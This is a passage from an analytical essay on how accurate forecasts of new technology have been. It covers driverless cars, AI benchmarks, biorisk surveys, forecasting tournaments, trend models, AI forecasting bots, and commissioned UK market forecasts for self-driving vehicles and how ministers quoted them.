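People with a commercial stake tended to give early dates for both driverless cars and AI. On driverless cars, this made companies' forecasts less accurate than those in the published literature. On AI, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters or the public, who had no commercial stake, because almost everyone else underestimated the pace of progress. Knowing that a forecaster has a stake therefore isn't enough to tell whether the forecast is too early or too late.

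AI companies had some advantages as forecasters. Their leaders see models before the public and decide how much to spend on the next one. The companies can also run a new model on a mathematics test without anyone's permission, whereas driverless-car companies depend on regulators.

Even so, some AI leaders' forecasts missed. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous site that tracks prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. It found that only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four misses were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't show how often such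 forecasts come true. They also don't contradict Todd, because the site counts an event that arrives a year late as a miss, while he counts it as a small error.

### A virology test and a laboratory

Forecasts that place an AI capability too far in the future matter most when officials use them to decide how long they have to prepare. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, months after they answered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from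 large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The researchers had recruited the experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, which is little help in judging how fast language models improve. But the superforecasters also underestimated the pace of improvement.

The panel's other answers remained useful because the researchers had asked about timing and consequences separately, so an official could act on the risk estimates without knowing when the capability would arrive. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI met that condition before the study came out in July 2025. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers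 of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The 1.5% is much harder to check, because a model that passes a test may not be able to help somebody make a virus. To study practical help, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in 2025, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks.

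| Novices who completed all three tasks | With the internet only | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but it made no detectable difference. After underestimating AI on the virology test, forecasters had overestimated its practical help in the laboratory. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although with only 17 of them the gap may partly be chance. The trial was also small, with percentages that come to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and it used models from mid-2025, so a repeat with newer ones could turn out differently.

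### Test scores and effects on society

Forecasters have generally found AI's test scores easier to predict than its effects on the world, at least when forecasting one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
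|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

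The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because the best score rose from 2% to 24% in December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before that jump was out of date by the end of 2024, and later forecasts were much higher.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many forecasters assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, though even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated how worried the public would become. Todd reports that most were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, so forecasts about society have not all erred in the same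 direction.

Forecasts about effects are also harder to check, sometimes because a company decides the outcome. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cyber-attacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts therefore had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on AI's power to persuade people, cannot be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

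## Expert judgment compared with forecasting tournaments and trend models

Experts expected driverless cars too soon and advances in AI too late. These errors count against expert judgment only if another method would have been more accurate. The main alternatives are forecasting tournaments and trend models, which assume that a past rate of change will continue.

### How a tournament works

In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament for human professionals and AI bots. The organisers wrote questions that would have definite answers within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and set out in advance what would settle each one. Even experienced question writers make mistakes, and Metaculus had to cancel 30 of its 327 questions.

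Entrants give a probability for a yes-or-no question and spread their probability over a range for a numerical one. In most tournaments they can revise their forecasts when news arrives. Some organisers score forecasts over the whole period a question was open, which rewards people who saw the answer early. Metaculus compared professionals with bots using only the forecasts that stood when each question closed.

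The Brier score has a drawback in a tournament, because a forecaster who answers only easy questions looks brilliant. Metaculus therefore also scores forecasters against each other. If an event happens after one side gave it a probability of *a* and the other gave it *b*, the first side scores

100 × ln(*a*/*b*)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots would score about −29. If the bots had given it 1%, they would score about −438, so a confident mistake can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

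When tournament organisers pick out the best entrants, they need a second set of questions to test them fairly, because anyone who comes top on the first set has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Metaculus chose its ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the bot team with the professional team on 99 other questions.

The last step is to combine the forecasts. Metaculus takes the team's median for yes-or-no questions and averages the members' probability distributions for numerical ones. A median of all the site's users, weighted towards recent forecasts, has ranked among its ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. But adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots in the summer tournament together finished almost level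 with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points a question worse.

A tournament organiser doesn't need to decide in advance who is an expert, so someone unknown to both the researcher and the sponsor can enter and win.

### Where superforecasters came from

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, which raised the awkward question of what "expert" meant if experts could differ so much (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that continued the recent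 past. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

Tetlock's next project looked for people who could forecast better. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency for the US intelligence services ran a tournament for university teams, on questions like those intelligence analysts face. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them about an hour's training, put some into groups, and each year named the top 2% as superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

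Those figures come from the winners, and most of the questions closed within a year. The control group was other volunteers, so the results show that organisers can find good forecasters and combine their answers well, but not that superforecasters know more about a technology than the engineers who build it.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

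By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as someone in the bottom 3% of the tournament.

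The near-tie overall hides larger differences by subject. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
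| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

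In both subjects, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which did not. We would expect this pattern if people who are optimistic about a technology tend to choose to work on it.

The institute also scored two rules that need no judgment, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. An official who worries about surprises will care most about the other questions, such as the one on the Olympiad medal, where assuming no change would have failed.

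The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Almost everyone had underestimated AI, and taking the median doesn't correct a shared error, so the effective number of experts on that subject was probably far below 169.

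The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run danger to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Because good forecasters were about as worried as poor ones, officials cannot use short-run accuracy to settle an argument about catastrophic risk. The next batch of answers is due in 2030. It includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% probability and the experts 9%.

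### Tournaments about electric and driverless cars

Researchers at the Wharton School ran two tournaments on new vehicle technology with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. The first, in 2016, drew 1,530 forecasters to 13 questions, four of them about driverless cars. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017) describe it in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*. The second ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600 forecasters to 17 questions, eight of them about driverless cars. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report its results under the same title.

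| Question | What the crowd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will Google announce public testing of fully driverless cars in a US city before 2017? | 30–50% at first, then falling | No; it did so in April 2017 |
| Will a US state pass a law allowing driverless cars on public roads between mid-August and the end of 2016? | Unlikely, until a Californian bill advanced | Yes, in September |
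| When will Tesla's software learn to take motorway exits? | Not before 2017, until Tesla announced it | September 2016 |
| Will China's electric car sales reach 500,000 in 2016? | About 80% until September, 7% at the end | Yes, 507,000 |
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | 15% | Yes, according to the organisers |
| How many Model 3 cars will Tesla deliver in the year to July 2018? | 36,000 to 43,000 | 28,394 |

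The forecasters were usually right by the end. In the second tournament, the consensus was correct from the start on five questions, moved to the right answer on ten, and stayed wrong on two. The forecasters also reacted quickly to news. Tesla had set a goal of 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3 cars in the second half of 2017, and the crowd at first put nearly 90% probability on 50,000 to 200,000 deliveries by July 2018. After poor production figures came out, it put more than 70% on fewer than 50,000. Direct Line's experts gave their date once, in 2018, and the published date has not changed since.

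Accurate forecasts made a few weeks before the deadline are of little use to someone planning years ahead, and the early forecasts leaned towards optimism. In the second tournament, the crowd was at first optimistic about six of the eight driverless-car questions, then lost confidence on five of them. The forecasters were volunteers on a public website, most with nothing to sell, so early optimism about a new technology can arise without commercial interest. The question writers may have contributed to the optimism by taking some of their thresholds from the targets of Tesla and the Chinese government, which gave forecasters a number to start from.

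Updating can also make a forecast worse. The forecasters had been right about China for months, but after following the monthly sales figures and reading about a scandal over false subsidy claims, they lowered their forecast from 80% to 7%. Their Brier score on the question was 0.86, compared with the 0.04 they would have received at 80%.

Forecasters got the Model 3 question wrong because they read it carelessly. They relied on a Bloomberg tracker that estimated how many cars Tesla was building, but the question was about deliveries. They did not change their forecasts even after Tesla published delivery figures.

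It is much less clear that the crowd was wrong about Waymo. The organisers settled that question as "yes" in March 2018, but the company did not open its driverless taxis to everyone in part of the Phoenix area until October 2020. By that meaning of "open to the public", the crowd was right to put 85% on "no". A tournament question must define its event, but readers still have to check whether the definition matches what they care about.

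Forecasting skill seemed to persist. Three of the ten best forecasters in 2016 were also among the ten best in the second tournament. Only 143 people took part in both, and the rankings favoured those who answered many questions, so far fewer than 1,600 people were really competing for a top-ten place. Even so, this overlap would be unlikely if accuracy were mostly luck.

Another question in 2016 concerned the cost of electric car batteries. In a published trend, the average cost fell by 14% a year, from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2007 to about $410 in 2014. Two more years at that rate would bring it to roughly $300. By the end, forecasters were 87% sure that the 2016 figure would be lower than that, and Kapoor and MacDuffie put it at $282, a slightly faster fall of 16% a year. Another 16% fall would give $237 for 2017, close to the researchers' figure of $236.

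That match makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers calculated each year's cost by fitting a line through published estimates, so the outcome was also a point on a trend. But it shows that a simple rule can supply much of a forecast without expert opinion.

### Trend models against experts

Forecasters of technology costs mostly use two such rules. Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips, has cost falling by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, from a study of aircraft factories in the 1930s, links cost to experience. Each doubling of everything produced so far cuts the cost by the same percentage:

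*C* = *C*₀(*X*/*X*₀)^(−*w*)

Here *C*₀ is today's cost, *X*₀ is the total produced so far, *C* is the cost once the total reaches *X*, and *w* measures how fast producers learn. If each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20%, *w* is about 0.32. An eightfold increase in the total is three doublings, so the cost falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of today's level. The modeller then uses the gaps between past costs and the rule to put a range around the forecast.

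*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests trend models against experts on six energy technologies for which both kinds of forecast existed. It compares the experts' forecasts, and model forecasts generated as if from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it.

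Two of the researchers, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon, had experience with elicitation from working on the study of 169 energy experts. Their result also matters for that study, because its experts were estimating costs in 2030. When Meng and colleagues forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', even though experts' ranges had already proved too narrow for 2019.

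Both the models and the experts also underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. The researchers suggest this was probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. A model that extrapolates past trends cannot predict a government decision to subsidise solar panels. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Adjusting every forecast of green technology in the same direction would therefore have been wrong in one of these two cases.

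Trend models need historical data, which new technologies lack. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites the shortage of deployment data as the reason for asking experts about a technology's design instead. In 2018 no company was running a driverless taxi service open to everyone, so there was no series of rides or fares to extrapolate. Forecasters who borrowed a curve from smartphones were extrapolating the wrong trend.

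Even with data, the modeller has to make choices that change the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* finds that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible versions of Wright's law produce materially different costs with the same learning rate. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and that over a decade Europe's cumulative production doubles once while the world's doubles four times. European makers' costs fall to 80% of today's level if they learn only from their own factories, but to 41% if they learn from everyone's. An energy ministry that saw only one of these figures would not know that the modeller had made this choice, and a sponsor could favour whichever figure suited it.

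Forecasters would have done well on AI by continuing the latest trend. Todd did worse by assuming that the faster progress of 2024 would partly fade. But forecasters in 2024 could see both a slow trend and a fast one, and they would have needed to know which to continue.

### Military forecasts that came true

One of the best results for long-range expert judgment comes from Kott and Perconti's (2018) *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each statement had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

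The 76% figure depends on how the forecasts were chosen, reworded and judged, so it does not show that experts are right 76% of the time. In 2018, the judges assessed forecasts for 2020. They could give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the prevailing view and the judges who knew most about the subject. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had tested a finished system, sold one or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", and dropped statements too vague to judge.

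Kott and Perconti's own comparison with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues shows the effect of these rules. In that study, only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead succeeded. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Foreseeing that something will exist somewhere by a certain date is much easier than predicting when it will appear. By the standard used for the weapons, "driverless taxis by 2021" was a correct forecast because Waymo was running them in Arizona, but it would not have left a British minister any better prepared.

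Kott and Perconti also say they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster can score well on such a test while missing the most important invention, such as the AI that surprised mathematicians in 2026.

The difference between subjects is more useful than the average. Statements about sensing, communications and cyber warfare scored 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. An older review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% right for computers and communications and fewer than half right elsewhere. Computing was already improving steadily in 1967, which suggests that good long-range forecasters may owe much of their success to an existing trend.

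### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute has also tested AI systems on ForecastBench, a continuing series of questions about the future. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and the others come from prediction platforms, where users' bets or forecasts produce a running probability. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

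"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi the test gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the remaining gap. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, and the test may have missed a real difference. The institute also warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It adjusts for the difficulty of later questions, but the comparison gets less reliable with time.

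Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old results from people who had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating are central to how superforecasters work. It also suspected that some AI systems copy the platforms' probabilities, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it had been shown.

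*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, gives the suspicion some support. Forecasters see the platform's probability in the question itself. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating it, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50, the institute's own basic test models scored 51.5 without that probability and 68.1 with it. Copying it would have earned about 70.9. But the superforecasters had seen the same probabilities, and they and Cassi came closest to outscoring the platform's probabilities. On this part of the benchmark, both the people and the machines were mostly starting from a crowd's forecast.

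Metaculus avoids the old-baseline problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions at almost the same time and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question, meaning they gave roughly 18% less probability to the actual outcomes. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, both too small to rule out chance. The professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard that summer.

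Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans, now thinks it is close. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest in August, though he works with a company that makes such a system. Forecasters had expected this to take longer. In February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

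Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas anyone can now put a question to an AI system. Even a small study can therefore afford forecasts. A consultant with ten interviews to do could get one the same day for each question that specifies a date, and ask her experts to explain any disagreement with it.

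Forecasters' estimates are not a reliable guide where the subject is AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September.

### Where tournaments stop being useful

Nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well in the short term will also forecast well for 2045, because nearly everything known about forecasting skill comes from questions that close within a few months or years. All of Metaculus's spring questions had answers by the end of May, but most questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were still open three years after it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes tournaments that would keep scoring short-term accuracy while trying new ways to settle long-term debates, which tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh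 the claims.

Questions that can be scored are also narrow. A tournament can ask how many Model 3 cars Tesla will deliver in a year, but a transport minister wants to know whether driverless taxis will make streets safer, and no single figure can settle that. Even twenty narrow questions may miss what matters. The sponsor can choose the questions in a tournament too, but it has little influence over the score once forecasters have answered them.

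Ministers often need to know what will happen if they act. This calls for a conditional question, such as "Will a driverless taxi service open in Leeds by 2029 if we relax the permit rules?", and forecasters can be scored on it only if ministers do relax the rules. Even then, the answer may mislead, because ministers are more likely to relax the rules when companies are nearly ready, so a high probability might reflect the companies' readiness rather than the effect of the change. Alexander makes the same point about elections and the economy. About a year before he wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

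A probability also comes with little explanation. Some tournaments seek explanations too. Metaculus chooses its professionals partly for how clearly they explain themselves, and the Wharton researchers learned a good deal from forecasters' comments. One forecaster noticed that a start-up was hiring an after-sales service manager, which suggested that it would soon take orders. The crowd gave that outcome a 1% chance in late November, and it happened in December. But these explanations concern whether something will happen by a certain date. They seldom mention problems that the question writer had not thought of, such as a taxi that cannot take a wheelchair. Interviews are better at bringing up such problems.

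| Method | What it gives | What it needs | Record on accuracy | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview study | Reasons, risks and disagreements in experts' own words | Experts with varied views and a faithful summary | Almost none, because most answers cannot be scored | Dates, and how common a view is |
| Structured elicitation | Probabilities and ranges, including for questions with little data | Trained experts, a fixed protocol and preferably test questions | Scoring by Cooke's method helps on test questions; experts lost to trend models on energy costs | Subjects outside the experts' field, and ranges that are too narrow |
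| Forecasting tournament | Probabilities that change with the news, and a track record for each forecaster | Checkable questions, many forecasters and time for the answers to arrive | Medians beat individuals; superforecasters and experts were about equal over three years | Distant dates, broad questions and the effects of a policy |
| Trend model | A forecast and a range from past rates of change | Years of consistent data | Beat experts on energy costs; individual forecasters failed to beat a simple trend rule | New technologies and sudden changes of pace |

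## How commissioned studies enter policy, and how to grade them

Officials usually encounter a forecast as a single figure in a speech, a press release or a trade body's evidence to Parliament, separated from the interviews and assumptions behind it. They seldom get to choose between an interview study, a forecasting tournament and a trend model. In Britain, a trade body and a government unit have each paid for two studies of what driverless cars will be worth to the country, and ministers and lobbyists have quoted the results since 2015.

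### The £51 billion prize

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), which represents the British motor industry, paid for the first study, KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, writes in the introduction that Britain should become a centre of excellence for such vehicles, and that SMMT wanted the consulting firm "to provide the evidence to back this ambition".

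KPMG read published forecasts, interviewed academics, carmakers' managers and people in neighbouring industries, and used a type of economic model that the Treasury recommends. It does not say how many people it interviewed. It forecast that by 2030 the vehicles would bring Britain 320,000 extra jobs and £51 billion a year in benefits.

| Part of the £51 billion | £ billion a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
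| Better use of time spent in the car | 20 |
| More efficient journeys | 15 |
| Cheaper insurance, running costs and parking | 5 |
| Wider effects on trade, productivity and other industries | 16 |
| Extra profit for producers | 2 |
| Extra tax revenue | 2 |
| Fewer accidents | 2 |
| Extra costs, such as road maintenance | −11 |

The largest item, £20 billion, has little to do with driverless cars. KPMG credits it to connectivity, meaning cars that exchange data with phones, roads and other vehicles. A commuter who can answer emails in a traffic jam is better off, but most of that gain never becomes anyone's income. KPMG itself forecast that the effect on GDP would be only 1% by 2030, far less than £51 billion. Only 25,000 of the 320,000 jobs would be in car manufacturing, and most of the others would depend on people travelling more easily and working more productively.

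The wording becomes firmer by the end of the document. Hawes writes that the benefits "could be" about £51 billion, while KPMG's head of automotive, John Leech, concludes that they will be. Most of the carmakers KPMG interviewed expected fully autonomous technology "after 2025", which could mean 2026 or 2050. In Leech's closing remarks, this becomes "from 2025".

Four years later, SMMT published a new forecast, this time using analysis by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) raised the expected benefit in 2030 to £62 billion a year and the expected number of jobs to 420,000. Yet it also reported a consensus that Level 5 cars were unlikely before 2035, later than previously expected.

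### The £41.7 billion market

The government's driverless-car unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), paid for the other two forecasts and also funds research and trials. The first forecast was *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). According to its introduction, CCAV needed to know the value of the technology "in order to build a business case for UK government support", including for many of CCAV's own investments.

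A change log shows that the consultants revised their first draft three times, each time after comments from CCAV. Clients often correct errors in drafts, but the log doesn't record what changed. Most commissioned studies disclose less.

CCAV had a larger part in the second forecast, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, which the government released in January 2021. The Catapult, an innovation centre, and the consultancies Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics estimated how many vehicles of Level 3 or above Britons would buy, multiplied that by a price, and estimated how much of the work British firms would do. The most important assumption was how fast British buyers would take up the vehicles. CCAV, which sponsored the forecast, wrote the scenarios for this, and the Catapult and Element Energy checked them.

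| Britain in 2035 | Central scenario | Low to high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of vehicles of Level 3 or above | £41.7 billion | £16.2 billion to £82.4 billion |
| Value of the self-driving technology in them | £6.4 billion | Not used in the headlines |
| Direct value added by British makers of the technology | £2.7 billion | £0.9 billion to £6.3 billion |
| Direct jobs making the technology | 23,400 | 8,000 to 53,800 |
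| Jobs in those makers' supply chains | 14,600 | Central scenario only |
| Jobs assembling the vehicles, mostly replacing existing ones | 49,000 | 18,800 to 108,100 |

The £41.7 billion is the price of about 1.36 million vehicles at roughly £30,700 each. About £4,700 of each £30,700 would pay for the self-driving technology, and the rest for a vehicle that most buyers would have needed anyway. Britain would import about £22 billion worth of the vehicles. The 38,000 jobs that later speakers quoted are the 23,400 direct jobs plus the 14,600 in supply chains. That total does not subtract the jobs that taxi drivers or insurers' staff might lose, which Connected Places Catapult lists as outside its scope.

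The central scenario also assumes that Britain is "the epicentre" of the technology and takes it up faster than other markets. When the consultants modelled North America pulling ahead after 2025, the British figure fell to £17.8 billion. Driverless taxis are in 15 American cities and none in Britain, so that scenario now looks more accurate than the central one.

The consultants stated all of this in the report. They also warned that there was not yet a consensus on costs, and told readers not to add the value of the technology to the value of the vehicles, which already includes it. Pinsent Masons' *Global market for connected and autonomous vehicle technologies to hit £970bn* had made that mistake when the 2017 forecast came out, reaching its headline figure by adding £907 billion for the vehicles to £63 billion for the technology inside them.

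### From the report to Parliament

The transport minister Rachel Maclean announced the £41.7 billion forecast at an American technology show on 13 January 2021. The UK government's press release, *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution*, called this the "full economic value" of self-driving vehicles. The study's figure was much narrower because it left out safety, time savings and effects on other industries. The release omitted the range and the fact that most of the money was for ordinary parts of the car, and it rounded the jobs figure up to "nearly 40,000".

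It also said that 40% of new cars in 2035 could have "self-driving capabilities". About a third of those would be Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over. The UK government repeated the 40% figure in the foreword to its later plan for self-driving vehicles. The vehicle-rental trade body BVRLA told its members in *New market forecast report on self-driving vehicles* that the technology "will be present" in 40% of new cars, and it rounded the number of jobs to 40,000.

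In evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2022, the trade body techUK said that the British market was "said to be valued at £41.7bn in 2035", a government figure, and that self-driving vehicles were likely to save 3,900 lives by 2030. The second figure came from the motor industry, in SMMT's 2019 report, where Hawes credits the lives saved to "today's driver assistance technology" as well as to future autonomous systems. Automatic emergency braking, which needs a driver, would therefore account for some of the lives that techUK credited to driverless cars.

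techUK's members, who include Waymo and the chip maker Nvidia, pay for its work. Its evidence named both companies as members, so the committee could see whose interests it represented. But the evidence also quoted the forecast in urging the government to keep investing in CCAV, which had paid for the forecast to help make the case for government support. A committee member might have taken the trade body and the ministry for two separate sources, although both were using one model with CCAV's own assumptions in it.

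By 2024 the forecast date had moved from 2035 to 2040. Pinsent Masons' *UK automated vehicle industry worth £40bn by 2040* reports that speakers at an SMMT event expected a market of up to £40 billion and 38,000 new jobs by 2040. The law firm doesn't trace the figures to a study, but they closely match the earlier forecast for 2035. A listener who hadn't seen that forecast would not have known the date had slipped.

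### What the forecasts promised for 2025

All four studies included a forecast for 2025.

| Published | Sponsor | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SMMT | 85% of vehicles built in Britain have Level 3 automation or higher |
| 2017 | CCAV | Britons buy £19 billion worth of vehicles of Level 3 or above |
| 2019 | SMMT | 18% of new vehicles in Britain are Level 3 or 4 |
| 2021 | CCAV | Britons buy 44,000 cars of Level 3 or above, worth £1.5 billion |

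Actual sales were probably close to zero. The few Level 3 systems on sale were for places such as Germany and parts of the United States, and Britain's full regulations for self-driving vehicles are not due until 2027. If sales were that low, even the last forecast's low scenario of 19,000 cars was too high. The forecast also assumed that Britons would buy about 2.75 million new cars of all kinds in 2025, but they bought about 2 million.

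The last forecast was by far the closest, as we would expect of one made only about five years ahead. But the differences between the two CCAV forecasts should have worried its readers. From the first to the second, the estimate for 2025 fell by more than 90%, while the estimate for 2035 rose by 42% after inflation. The consultants explained that the market had developed slowly, but that they now expected the technology, and the electric cars carrying it, to cost more. Part of the larger "opportunity" forecast for 2035 therefore came from buyers paying higher prices.

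Ministers quoted only the figure for 2035, which nobody could yet check. If a press release had also given the old and new forecasts for 2025, journalists could have judged how far to trust the 2035 figure.

### Whose knowledge gets into policy

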